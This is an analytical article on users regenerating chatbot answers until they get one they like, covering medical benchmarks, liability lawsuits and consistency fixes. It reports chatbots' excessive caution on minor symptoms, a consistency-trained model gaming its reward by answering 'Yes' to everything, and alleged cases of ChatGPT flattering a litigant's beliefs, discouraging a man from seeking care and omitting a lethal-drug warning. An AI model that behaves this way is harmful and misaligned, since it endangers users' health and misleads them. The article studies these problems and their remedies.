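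To calculate such a score, testers grade several answers to each question and work out the expected lowest grade among *k* of them picked at random. They then average the results over all the questions. Suppose that nine of ten answers to a question score 0.8 and the other scores 0.2. The worst-of-1 score is the average, 0.74. Three answers picked at random have a 30% chance of including the bad one, so the worst-of-3 score is 0.62. The worst-of-5 score is 0.50, and the worst-of-10 score is 0.20, because picking all ten answers always includes the bad one.

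OpenAI's o3 model averaged 0.60 on HealthBench, while the August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 0.32. TechRound reports that when a model answered the same question 16 times, its worst score could be a third below its average, which would be about 0.40 for a model with o3's average. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a research survey, also reports a drop of a third and says models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. The woman's question may involve both an emergency and missing information.

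Scores fell more steeply in another medical test, *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which had six models answer each of 60 clinical cases ten times. When only the worst of the ten answers counted, the score of the best model, MedGPT, fell by about a third, and the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 fell by two thirds. DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 on the worst of one to three answers and about 0.4 on the worst of ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended below 0.1, but its score was already low, since it also had the lowest average on all 30 of the benchmark's criteria.

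The ranking deserves some caution because several of the researchers work for the company that owns MedGPT. The scoring method may also explain part of the decline. On 13 of the 30 criteria, an answer could only pass or fail, so one bad answer in ten reduced a case's score to zero. DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers, and taking the lowest of ten grades also selects its harshest mistakes. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may vary less.

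A worst-of-*k* score also differs slightly from the quality of the answer a persistent user keeps. The score sets a floor, because the woman can't keep an answer worse than the worst of the *k*. But the worst answer may be one she would never choose, such as advice to call an ambulance for a pulled muscle.

Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, came closer to measuring what she would choose. They gave 22 OpenAI models 45 descriptions of symptoms that people had posted online, repeating each description ten times. The models had to recommend emergency care, an ordinary doctor's visit or self-care, and two physicians decided which was right. They then tried several ways of combining the ten answers, including keeping only the least urgent one, as someone who wants to stay home would.

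Keeping the least urgent answer made the advice more accurate, by 4 percentage points on average, and keeping the most urgent answer made it 6 points less accurate, because the models were far too cautious. A majority vote changed almost nothing. When self-care was enough, GPT-5.2 with reasoning recommended it only about 1% of the time. In those cases, a user who rejected its warnings until it told them to stay home would have ended up with the right advice.

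That result shouldn't reassure the woman, because only two of the 45 cases were emergencies. Most models recognized both every time, but GPT-5 with reasoning gave less urgent advice in 3 of its 20 attempts. Keeping its least urgent answer would have missed at least one of the two emergencies. With so few emergencies, the gains on minor complaints easily outweighed such a mistake in the average. A chatbot that is too cautious about minor complaints can still be not cautious enough about serious ones. In the triage test described earlier, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of about half the emergencies. Kopka and colleagues warn users against picking the least urgent answer because it could miss emergencies "with fatal consequences". They do think it is reasonable to ask several times, preferably with different models, and weigh all the answers critically.

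They also recommend that testers report the average over all ten answers, because it reflects the advice an average user receives. That is the right measure for people who ask once, but for people who keep asking until they are told they can stay home, a better test would take the most reassuring of several answers and report the results for emergencies separately.

### What an average hides

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* cites a physician-led 2026 test in which four leading chatbots gave unsafe responses 5% to 13% of the time. As with the errors on urgent cases discussed earlier, these rates don't show whether a chatbot failed occasionally on many questions or every time on a few. Asking again exposes more people to unsafe answers only if the failures are occasional.

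Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how failures were spread for two small open models. They sent each model 5,694 requests from a safety-test collection, five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 tries per request | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 tries per request | 7.54% | 0.63% |
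| Requests with at least one unsafe answer, 5 tries | 771 | 84 |
| Requests with at least one unsafe answer, 150 tries | 1,554 | 290 |

The averages barely changed, but the number of requests known to produce an unsafe answer doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Five tries were enough to estimate how often the models failed, but too few to identify many of the requests that could make them fail.

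The failures were also concentrated in a minority of requests. If Qwen's 7.5% risk had applied equally to every request, five tries would have produced at least one failure on about 32% of them, and 150 tries on practically all of them. The actual shares were 14% and 27%.

These figures come from an automated grader that agreed with a human on only 80% of the answers they both judged. Across 150 answers, a few grading mistakes could make a request look risky when it isn't. The requests also tested the models' safety rules in general rather than their medical judgment, so the percentages are weak evidence of how models answer questions about chest pressure.

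Asking every question 150 times would be expensive, but testers can choose which questions to repeat. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to use the wording and meaning of requests to predict which of those that passed the first five tries were likely to fail later. Retesting only the 10% it ranked riskiest found 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected from choosing at random. Medical testers might do the same by starting with cases that resemble known failures.

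Repetition is less useful for finding mistakes that a model makes every time. Wind and colleagues found that the most dangerous errors in their radiology test came from a small set of questions on which many models chose the same harmful answer. All 34 models got one of these questions wrong, and 33 of them made an error that could seriously harm a patient. On a question like that, the worst of ten answers may be no worse than the first, so a score that stays level as *k* grows is reassuring only if it started high.

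### Are repeated retries a warning sign?

A company can see from its logs that a woman has read five warnings about chest pressure and then asked a sixth time. It could reasonably treat this as a warning sign. She is in danger if the warnings were right, her persistence suggests she doesn't want to act on them, and each retry gives her another chance to be told she can wait.

But a person who has received five false alarms leaves the same record. Kopka and colleagues chose 45 cases to reflect how common each level of urgency is among people seeking such advice online, so the proportions give a rough idea of the numbers. If a chatbot told all 45 people to get medical care and they were all equally likely to keep retrying, 13 would be right to doubt the advice, 30 would need only an ordinary appointment, and two would be having an emergency. People in real danger may retry more or less often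 than others, but unless they retry much more often, most users flagged for retrying would not be having an emergency.

Some of the others would be anxious. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) describes how people with these disorders repeatedly seek reassurance, which briefly relieves their anxiety but helps to keep the disorder going. Relatives eventually tire of answering, but a chatbot's response can be "rephrased and regenerated until the answer matches the doubt". The paper suggests asking patients how they knew when to stop. Someone using a chatbot for a task stops when the task is finished, while someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. An answer shopper does too, so the question can distinguish both from ordinary users but not from each other.

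In one psychiatric case, for example, described in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026), a woman in her twenties asked ChatGPT to predict whether graduate schools would accept her and whether her former boyfriend would come back. She knew that chatbots tend to flatter, so she told it not to "sugarcoat" its responses, then asked whether it was "just saying that". The predictions about graduate school made her more distressed, but she found it hard to stop asking. She used ChatGPT up to several times a day when her life was uncertain, but could go days without it when things were more settled. She eventually raised the problem with her therapist herself.

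Neither work establishes how large the problem is. Armstrong's report covers one patient and can't establish cause, and Zaboski and colleagues have not yet validated the framework they propose. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* discusses cyberchondria, in which repeated health searches feed a person's anxiety, and says that no direct evidence has yet established that generative AI causes it.

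A chatbot's excessive caution may cause some retries. Kopka and colleagues warn that telling people to see a doctor about every minor symptom may make vulnerable users more anxious and lead them to seek more reassurance. A company that then treated their retries as suspicious would penalize them for a fault in its own product.

The company's response to the sign therefore matters more than whether it looks for one. Zaboski and colleagues suggest that therapists could agree on limits with their patients, such as one question and no rephrasing. They haven't tested this, and they note that a distressed patient can open a new session. An app that imposed such limits on its own would also be doing so without knowing why the user was retrying. It could instead ask whether the symptoms have changed, or what makes it hard to see a doctor. Answering would be a small burden for an anxious or wrongly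 warned user, and the woman's answer might reveal that she can't afford the visit.

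## Who is responsible for the answer the user keeps?

The user and the company that runs the chatbot are usually both responsible. The user chose the answer, but the company's system produced it, and blaming one doesn't clear the other. Each one's share of the responsibility depends mainly on what the user knew, who is harmed, and what the company could reasonably have done to prevent the harm.

Courts have given little direct guidance. Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI doesn't depend on a regenerated answer, and neither do two lawsuits over ChatGPT's health advice or two 2026 rulings on whether chat logs are confidential. Predicting how a court would treat answer shopping therefore means inferring from general legal rules, which vary between US states.

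### The argument for blaming the user

Suppose the woman with chest pressure reads nine answers telling her to see a doctor today. The tenth says she can wait, so she stays home and has a heart attack. The argument that she is responsible goes like this:

1. She saw the contrary answers.
2. She freely chose which answer to keep.
3. Her choice, and not the answer itself, caused her to rely on it.
4. Someone who knowingly and freely brings about a harm takes over responsibility for it from whoever supplied the means.

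Her chat history may prove that she saw the warnings, but she might not have understood that they still counted. If she assumed that the tenth answer improved on the others, as a new weather forecast improves on yesterday's by using newer data, she had no reason to weigh it against them. To see the danger, she needed to know that all ten answers came from the same model, with the same information about her, and that the last one differed by chance.

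A company that raises the legal defense called assumption of risk must show that the injured person knew about the particular risk, understood it and accepted it voluntarily. Knowing that chatbots make mistakes is probably not enough, because the particular risk in answer shopping is that someone who keeps asking will eventually get bad advice from a model that usually gives good advice.

People can't always escape responsibility by avoiding knowledge. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, the law treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The US Supreme Court set out these two conditions in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case. Lawyers mostly use the doctrine to prove what a defendant knew, so it wouldn't by itself defeat the woman's claim for damages. It is still a useful moral test. She would meet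 both conditions if she thought she was probably having a heart attack and didn't call a nurse because she was afraid of being told so. She wouldn't meet them if the tenth answer convinced her that she was fine, though she might still be at fault for being so easily convinced.

Users choose to regenerate an answer, but some people, such as those with obsessive-compulsive disorder, find it very hard to stop. Someone who can't afford a doctor has a strong reason to hope that care can wait, so keeping a reassuring answer is easier to forgive, though still voluntary. The app can also influence the choice, for example by showing only the latest answer.

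The claim about causation is too simple. Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened but for a particular act. If the woman would have stayed home whatever answer she got, neither the tenth answer nor her choice of it caused the delay. If a tenth warning would have sent her to a doctor, both caused it, because she would have gone without the answer that she could wait, and also if she had taken the nine warnings seriously.

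The last step is the weakest, because one person can become responsible without relieving another. A pharmacist who hands over the wrong drug is still at fault if the patient didn't read the label. US law once came close to the opposite view. In most states, a plaintiff whose own carelessness contributed to an injury recovered nothing. Only a handful of states still follow that rule.

### The argument for blaming the company

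The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. The company's system wrote every answer, including the harmful one.
2. The company provided the button.
3. It could foresee that some people would keep asking until they got a welcome answer.
4. It knew that answers vary, and many users didn't.

Even if all of this is true, the company may not have been careless. Its system also wrote nine warnings, and a wrong answer, like a wrong diagnosis, doesn't prove negligence. A model that gave bad advice about a possible heart attack one time in ten would be hard to defend if rival models did so one time in a thousand, but easier to defend if nobody knew how to build a better one.

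Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, a commentary on the Nippon case, separates liability for what a system wrote from liability for what its designers allowed it to write. If a user kept the tenth answer, a court taking the first approach would look for faults in that answer, while a court taking the second would ask whether the company should have let its system generate it without regard for the other nine. The second approach suits answer shopping better because each answer may look reasonable on its own.

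The commentary favors treating such cases as product liability. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. For legal questions, the alternative it proposes includes making the chatbot refuse to draw conclusions about a particular user's case, no matter what the user instructs. It acknowledges that no court had yet applied product law to generative AI in this context. Such refusals would prevent the man with the settlement from regenerating answers until he got the one he wanted, but they would also prevent someone who can't afford a lawyer from getting a correct and useful negative answer.

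There are stronger grounds for criticizing the company for making retries effortless for every kind of question, with no distinction between assessing a possible heart attack and writing a poem, than for offering the button at all. The button has many innocent uses, and if the company removed it, users could still paste the question into a new chat.

Companies can hardly deny knowing that answers vary. OpenAI's HealthBench test measured how much worse an answer could be when the same question was repeated. OpenAI could have foreseen that users might seek out the worst answer, though the test doesn't prove that it expected them to. In 2026, Kopka and colleagues explicitly warned users against doing so.

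A company may know that some users regenerate answers until one suits them without knowing that a particular user is doing it now. A nurse who hears the same question ten times in an hour knows that something is wrong, but a company's servers may record ten requests without anyone noticing. That excuse is less convincing if the company could easily detect repeated questions about emergencies and chose not to look, which would resemble willful blindness.

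### Dividing the responsibility

Under comparative fault, which replaced the old rule in most states, a jury gives each party a percentage of the blame. Suppose the woman's heart attack costs her $100,000, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on her and 40% on the company. She would recover $40,000 in California but nothing in Illinois, which bars claims by plaintiffs who are more than 50% at fault.

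The percentages have to add up to 100 because the court is dividing the damages, but moral blame has no fixed total to divide. If the woman could have prevented the harm by heeding the warnings, and the company could have prevented it with a modest change to its app, each may deserve serious criticism, and the fault of one doesn't reduce the fault of the other.

The woman probably bears most of the responsibility, assuming she knew that answers vary by chance. The nine warnings in her history were good evidence that she needed a doctor, and she disregarded them. She was also the one who stood to suffer, and adults may take risks with their own health that they may not impose on others. The company would bear more of the responsibility if it had known that its model occasionally reassured people with her symptoms and had done nothing.

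Two parents are suing OpenAI over the overdose of their son, Sam, in a case that raises a loosely similar problem. Dataconomy (2026) reports that, according to their complaint, ChatGPT cautioned Sam about taking diphenhydramine, cocaine and alcohol together, but later advised him to mix the herbal drug kratom with Xanax without warning that this could be lethal. Sam had asked different questions, so he wasn't choosing between contradictory answers. OpenAI might say that the cautions should have made him wary. His parents might answer that because ChatGPT had warned him before, it seemed more trustworthy when it gave no warning. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, OpenAI says the conversations involved an earlier version that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

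A user who doesn't know that answers vary has a much better excuse. Suppose a man finds the first answer too long and presses the button to get a shorter one, which says that his symptoms can wait. The first answer said otherwise, but he may reasonably believe that the second corrects it. He didn't assume a risk he had never heard of, and he wasn't willfully blind if he suspected nothing. A jury could still find him partly at fault, because comparative fault also covers what a reasonable person would have noticed. As more people learn how chatbots work, this excuse will become harder to accept.

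When a parent chooses for a child, the person who suffers the harm had no part in the choice. A father might ask whether his daughter's fever can wait until morning, read several warnings and keep the one answer that says it can. He has a duty to protect her, so he has less right to take a risk than the woman with chest pressure. But his fault doesn't reduce what the company owes the child. Courts generally don't treat a parent's carelessness as the child's own, though some may assign the parent a share of the damages. States also disagree about whether a parent can sign away a child's right to sue, so the terms of use he accepted might not bind her.

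Laws that protect children who use chatbots may not help her either, because the person typing in this example is an adult. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026. It prohibits certain behavior when a companion chatbot interacts with someone under 18.

A third party who bears the cost has the strongest claim to compensation, because they neither wrote the answer nor chose it. If the man with the settlement files a hopeless motion, the insurer has to pay lawyers to oppose it. Whether he or the chatbot company is more to blame affects who should pay the insurer, but not how much the insurer lost.

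### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

This is roughly the insurer's position in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*. Graciela Dela Torre's lawyer told her that her settlement was final. She then turned to ChatGPT, which allegedly agreed that he was gaslighting her, and dozens of court filings followed. The complaint doesn't allege that she regenerated an answer, and it doesn't describe any warning from ChatGPT that she could have discarded.

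Nippon Life Insurance Company of America claims that OpenAI induced a woman to break a legal settlement, helped her abuse the court process and practiced law without a license. The insurer is seeking $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. In its complaint, the insurer counts 30 filings in the original case after her motion to reopen it, and 44 motions and other requests in a second suit. One filing cited a court decision that, according to the insurer, doesn't exist.

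The insurer argues that Dela Torre, who had no legal experience and reported problems with her hands and elbows, could not have filed so much without ChatGPT. That plausibly explains the number of filings, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT gave her the idea of reopening the case, because she had already written to her lawyer about it.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company argued that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, and uses no legal knowledge or skill. It also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use the tool, and that whether her arguments were appropriate was "a question of her actions" for the judge in her own cases. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI's position is that the complaint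 should be directed at people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions.

OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and is responsible for its product. Kalish reports that Nippon also accuses OpenAI of knowing about Dela Torre's chats through its monitoring. That allegation would need evidence, since software that scans chats for dangerous content wouldn't necessarily alert anyone to a disability claimant's settlement.

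Nippon has also cited research finding that AI agents persist and adapt in ways that the law usually associates with intent. OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough and that the AI must have desired the outcome. This dispute matters less for answer shopping, because a company could be negligent in letting users collect contradictory medical answers even if neither it nor its model intended harm.

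Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because it praises ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while denying that ChatGPT can give legal advice. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since a legal handbook can help people without practicing law, though a handbook doesn't read a client's letter and tell her that her lawyer is manipulating her. Kalish thinks the case would be clear-cut if an unlicensed friend had given Dela Torre the same help. He also notes that Nippon didn't sue under a 1917 Illinois law that bars corporations from providing legal services, which seems a more obvious fit than the older law for unlicensed individuals.

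If the allegations are true, Dela Torre's share of the responsibility grew over time. When she first asked about her lawyer's letter, she had one professional opinion and a chatbot answer that contradicted it. She could reasonably have looked for another lawyer. After the judge refused to reopen the case in February 2025, she had a ruling from someone with the authority to decide. According to the complaint, she then used ChatGPT to add Nippon to her second lawsuit. By then it was much harder for her to claim that she had been misled about whether the settlement was final. OpenAI's defense is still weaker than in the case of the nine warnings, because it can't point to any cautious advice from ChatGPT that she ignored.

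The suit was still pending on October 9, 2026. According to Stanford Law School's commentary, the court should decide the case on whether OpenAI designed ChatGPT carelessly, because a ruling that ChatGPT can't practice law would not necessarily settle that question.

### Relying on advice in good faith

Courts already hold people responsible for what they file, whatever software they used. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, reports that a Missouri appeals court ordered a man without a lawyer to pay $10,000 over a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases, and that a litigant in Michigan had to pay $2,900 for similar errors. In January 2026, a federal appeals court declined to punish another such litigant, but reminded people who represent themselves that they must "shoulder responsibility" for accuracy. These decisions concern the documents filed and don't address how many answers the litigants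 had read first.

The man with the settlement might reply that he honestly relied on advice. US courts let people who relied on a lawyer raise an advice-of-counsel defense, which can show that they didn't mean to break the law. They must usually have asked before acting, told the lawyer all the important facts, honestly wanted to know whether their plan was legal, and followed the advice. A chatbot isn't a lawyer, so the man almost certainly couldn't use this defense.

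Its conditions are still a good test of whether his reliance was reasonable. If he left out the release he had signed, the answer didn't address his actual case. If he gave the chatbot every fact but kept asking until it agreed with him, he met the disclosure condition but failed the good-faith one, because he was looking for permission. A client would have the same problem if five lawyers told him the case was over and he showed the court only a letter from a sixth who disagreed.

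A person who uses the defense also usually gives up the confidentiality of their other legal advice on the same subject, so they can't show the court the favorable opinion and hide the rest. If the same principle applied to chatbots, the man couldn't present the answer he kept without also producing the ones he discarded.

### A suit over delayed care

The medical case closest to the woman's is Scott Winters's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued in San Francisco on July 22, 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries that nearly killed him.

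According to the complaint, as reported by Quartz (2026), Winters spent months asking the chatbot about symptoms such as dizziness and unstable blood pressure. It allegedly told him to stay home and rest in a recliner, and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, his lawyers say the model, ChatGPT-4o, appealed to his religious identity and encouraged him to withdraw from friends, family and doctors. The suit makes eight claims, including negligence and violations of California's consumer protection and privacy laws.

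In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. These are the two sides' opening positions, and no court has tested the allegations.

If the allegations are true, Winters's case is nearly the reverse of the one with nine warnings. The chatbot repeatedly reassured him and gave him no cautious answers to disregard. OpenAI could still argue that his symptoms were reason enough to see a doctor. Under California's comparative fault rule, that argument could reduce his damages without ending his case. It would be stronger against someone who had also read nine warnings.

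### Terms of use and the New York bill

OpenAI's terms give the company another reason to blame users. A version that took effect on October 29, 2025 prohibited using OpenAI's services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes the update as mostly a wording change and reports that ChatGPT still produced legal advice when asked. OpenAI said the model's behavior hadn't changed.

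Lawyers interviewed for the article thought OpenAI's terms were meant to shift responsibility to users, but one doubted that this would be enough in court. The terms may make it harder to claim malpractice, which usually requires an agreement to give professional advice. They may also let OpenAI countersue a user for breaking the rules.

Nippon's complaint uses the same change in terms against OpenAI, arguing that the company knew people were using ChatGPT for legal advice but did not prohibit it in the earlier terms. Dela Torre's first requests came about nine months before the update. Stanford Law School's commentary adds that a manufacturer can't use a disclaimer to excuse a design that makes a product unreasonably dangerous.

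Terms like these seem particularly weak against answer shopping. A statement that ChatGPT is no substitute for a doctor doesn't explain that the next answer may contradict the last one for no medical reason, so it doesn't prove that the woman understood the risk she was taking. It also can't easily bind people who never agreed to it, such as the insurer.

A New York bill, S7263, would prohibit companies from letting their chatbots give substantive advice that only a licensed professional may legally give, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Anyone harmed could sue for their actual losses, and for legal fees if the violation was willful. Companies could not escape liability by telling users that the chatbot isn't human.

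That clause doesn't ban all disclaimers, and it doesn't clearly settle the effect of a warning that answers may be wrong or may change. The bill would also leave room for the argument about the user's choice, because the woman would still have to show that her losses arose from the prohibited advice. A company could answer that they arose from her decision to ignore the warnings in nine better answers. She could reply that those nine warnings might also be illegal under the bill, if they amounted to practicing medicine.

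The bill would make whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot liable, but not developers that only license the technology. The woman could sue OpenAI if she used ChatGPT, but would probably have to sue the hospital if she used a hospital's chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, doubts that the bill would do much to stop unlicensed advice and expects it mainly to create more lawsuits.

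S7263 is not law. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the bill's last action was a referral to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, and it was still there in September. The two-year session ends with 2026, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass by then. It is also uncertain whether Governor Hochul would sign it. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she vetoed a much milder bill in November, partly because she thought it might violate free-speech protections.

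### Chat logs as evidence

A complete log could settle many of these disputes about what happened, because it would show how many answers the woman received, in what order, and how quickly she moved on. Ten answers in 40 seconds would suggest that she hadn't read most of them. The log could help either side, since it would prove both that she had received warnings and that the company had a record of her asking repeatedly.

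The log is useful only if it includes the discarded answers, which a saved conversation or screenshot may leave out. Even a full log can't prove that the user understood an answer or that it changed what she did. A court would need other evidence to show that, such as a message the user sent her sister saying the chatbot had told her she was fine.

On February 10, 2026, two federal courts reached different results on whether the other side in a legal case can obtain the log. Both cases involved people who had used chatbots for legal matters, according to Stanford Law School's commentary. In *United States v. Heppner*, a judge in New York held that a criminal defendant's documents from the consumer version of Claude were not confidential. The judge reasoned that Claude isn't a licensed professional, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose user data, and no lawyer had told the defendant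 to use Claude.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan judge protected the ChatGPT materials of a woman representing herself as work product, which is material people prepare for a lawsuit. The judge considered ChatGPT a tool, so using it was not like showing the material to an opponent.

If the man with the settlement represents himself, *Warner* suggests he may be able to keep his discarded answers private. If he has a lawyer but consults a chatbot on his own, *Heppner* suggests the insurer may be able to see those answers. Neither decision binds other courts. The woman with chest pressure would have less protection in either situation, because she wasn't preparing a lawsuit when she asked about her symptoms.

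Once people expect a lawsuit, they generally have to preserve relevant evidence. If the man deliberately erased the answers indicating that his case was over, a federal court could let the jury assume that they were unfavorable to him.

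## Can a system prevent it by giving everyone one steady answer?

A company can make its chatbot give the same answer every time it gets the same question, which would make the regenerate button useless for answer shopping. But no method reliably blocks all four ways of asking again, and if the steady answer is wrong, everyone who asks gets the wrong answer.

The table lists what each method blocks, assuming that memory adds nothing to a new chat.

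| Method | Regenerate button | Same question, new chat | Reworded question | Pushing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 alone | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Temperature 0 with repeatable computation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stored answers | Yes | Yes | Only if the software recognizes the question | No |
| Training for consistency | Partly | Partly | Partly | Untested |
| Written guideline | Mostly | Mostly | Probably, if the facts stay the same | Probably, if the facts stay the same |
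| Majority answer | Mostly | Mostly | Only if the majority stays the same | Only if the majority stays the same |
| No regenerate button | Yes | No | No | No |

### Making the computation repeatable

Temperature 0 removes the random choice of words but leaves the rounding differences described earlier. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured their effect by asking an open model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

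The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on how busy the server was, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the researchers had done little to optimize it.

The guarantee holds only while the hardware and software stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of processors can change the answers, especially from models that reason at length. The man with the settlement might therefore get a different answer next month if the company buys new chips or updates the model.

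Temperature 0 can also lock in the wrong conclusion, because the model picks the most likely next word at each step, not the most likely overall answer. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of opening its reply to the woman with chest pressure one way and a 40% chance of opening it another way. After the first opening, it tells her to wait 55% of the time and to see a doctor 45% of the time. After the second, it always tells her to see a doctor. With ordinary sampling, it would tell her to see a doctor 67% of the time. At temperature 0, it would always tell her to wait, because it would take the first opening and then the more likely continuation.

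### Storing an answer or taking a vote

A simpler method is to save the first answer to a question and return it whenever the same text arrives. This works best for general questions, such as what "release" means in a settlement. Few people describe chest pressure in identical words, so to block many retries, the software would have to recognize similar questions. It might then give two patients the same advice even though only one of them mentioned a stent. The company would also have to replace saved answers when the law or medical guidance changed.

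A stored answer is still one random sample from the model. If the model reaches one conclusion 70% of the time and another 30%, the first person to ask has a 30% chance of getting the less common conclusion, and everyone who asks later will get the same answer as the first person.

The software could reduce that risk by generating several hidden answers and showing only the majority conclusion. With 11 answers, the minority conclusion would win about 8% of the time. A user who triggered ten separate votes would still have a 56% chance of seeing it at least once, so the company would need to store the result or include many more answers in each vote. Generating 11 answers also takes roughly 11 times as much computing as generating one.

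### Training for consistency

Consistency training is meant to make a model give the same advice however a user words the question. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) had a model write a group of answers and scored each one with a formula. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

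Each group contained answers to a question in two versions, one from a man and one from a woman. The score, or reward, had two parts:

*R* = *αH* + *βF*, where *α* + *β* = 1.

*H* is the entropy of the text, −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), where *p*(*v*) is the share of the text made up of the symbol *v*. The researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 and treated a more varied mix of symbols as a sign of a more informative answer. *F* is a stability score that rises as the entropies of the paired answers get closer. The weights *α* and *β* set the balance between informativeness and stability.

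The researchers trained a very small model, with 1 billion parameters, on questions about jobs and investments. On job questions, average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterward. On investment questions, it rose from 4.35 to 4.45 for men and fell from 4.56 to 4.48 for women.

These results are weak evidence that the method works. The original gaps were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07 for jobs and 0.16 for investments), so there may have been little inconsistency to remove. After training, the *p*-values rose to 0.84 and 0.72, which doesn't prove the answers were equivalent. The gap grew from 0.004 to 0.085 on one question, about leaving a government pension for a higher salary.

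More fundamentally, the reward doesn't measure whether two answers recommend the same thing. "Don't wait, call a doctor" and "Wait, don't call a doctor" contain the same words and have practically the same entropy. Prabhune and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may miss aspects of consistency that users care about. Their source data included health questions, but they reported no results for those.

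*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) compares the answers more directly. Its method has a model generate four answers to each of six rewordings of a question, then trains the model by rewarding each answer for sharing words with the answers to the other rewordings. On a trivia test, where training also rewarded correct answers, consistency across rewordings rose from 77.8% to 91.3% and accuracy from 56% to 77%. On one set of open-ended questions, with no reward for correctness, consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7% without a loss of accuracy. The questions in these tests were general ones. The paper also warns that a consistent model may repeat the same wrong or generic answer.

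That happened in an experiment reported in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which trained a small medical model on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When training rewarded the model only for giving the same answer to reworded questions, it learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy dropped to chance.

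Adding a penalty for wrong answers solved this problem. Rewording then reversed 4.4% of answers, down from 14.6%, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, which could have been due to chance. On a second collection of X-rays, reversals fell from 13.6% to 7.8%. Someone who kept rewording a question could still find reversals. The rewordings tested also kept the question's meaning, whereas the woman's "It's probably indigestion, can it wait?" suggests an answer.

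### Following a written guideline

In the triage system built by Janiszewski and colleagues, a fixed rule, not the model, chooses the advice. The model picks one of 314 guidelines that nurses use on the telephone and answers its questions as true or false. The rule then recommends the most urgent level of care with a "true" answer. The researchers could trace each recommendation to a particular question, which would give the woman something specific to check.

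The system was both steadier and more accurate than the same model working alone. It was right on 95% of 566 test cases, compared with 47% for the model alone. But the guidelines' publisher wrote those cases, each to test one guideline question. On two outside collections of cases, accuracy was only 41% and 58%. Clinical experts thought the outside cases left out details that a nurse would have asked about.

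The system treats anything missing from the description as absent, so leaving out a fact can lower the recommended urgency. If it told the woman which symptom triggered the warning, she would know what to leave out next time. The researchers are developing a version that asks for missing information, though she could still answer dishonestly.

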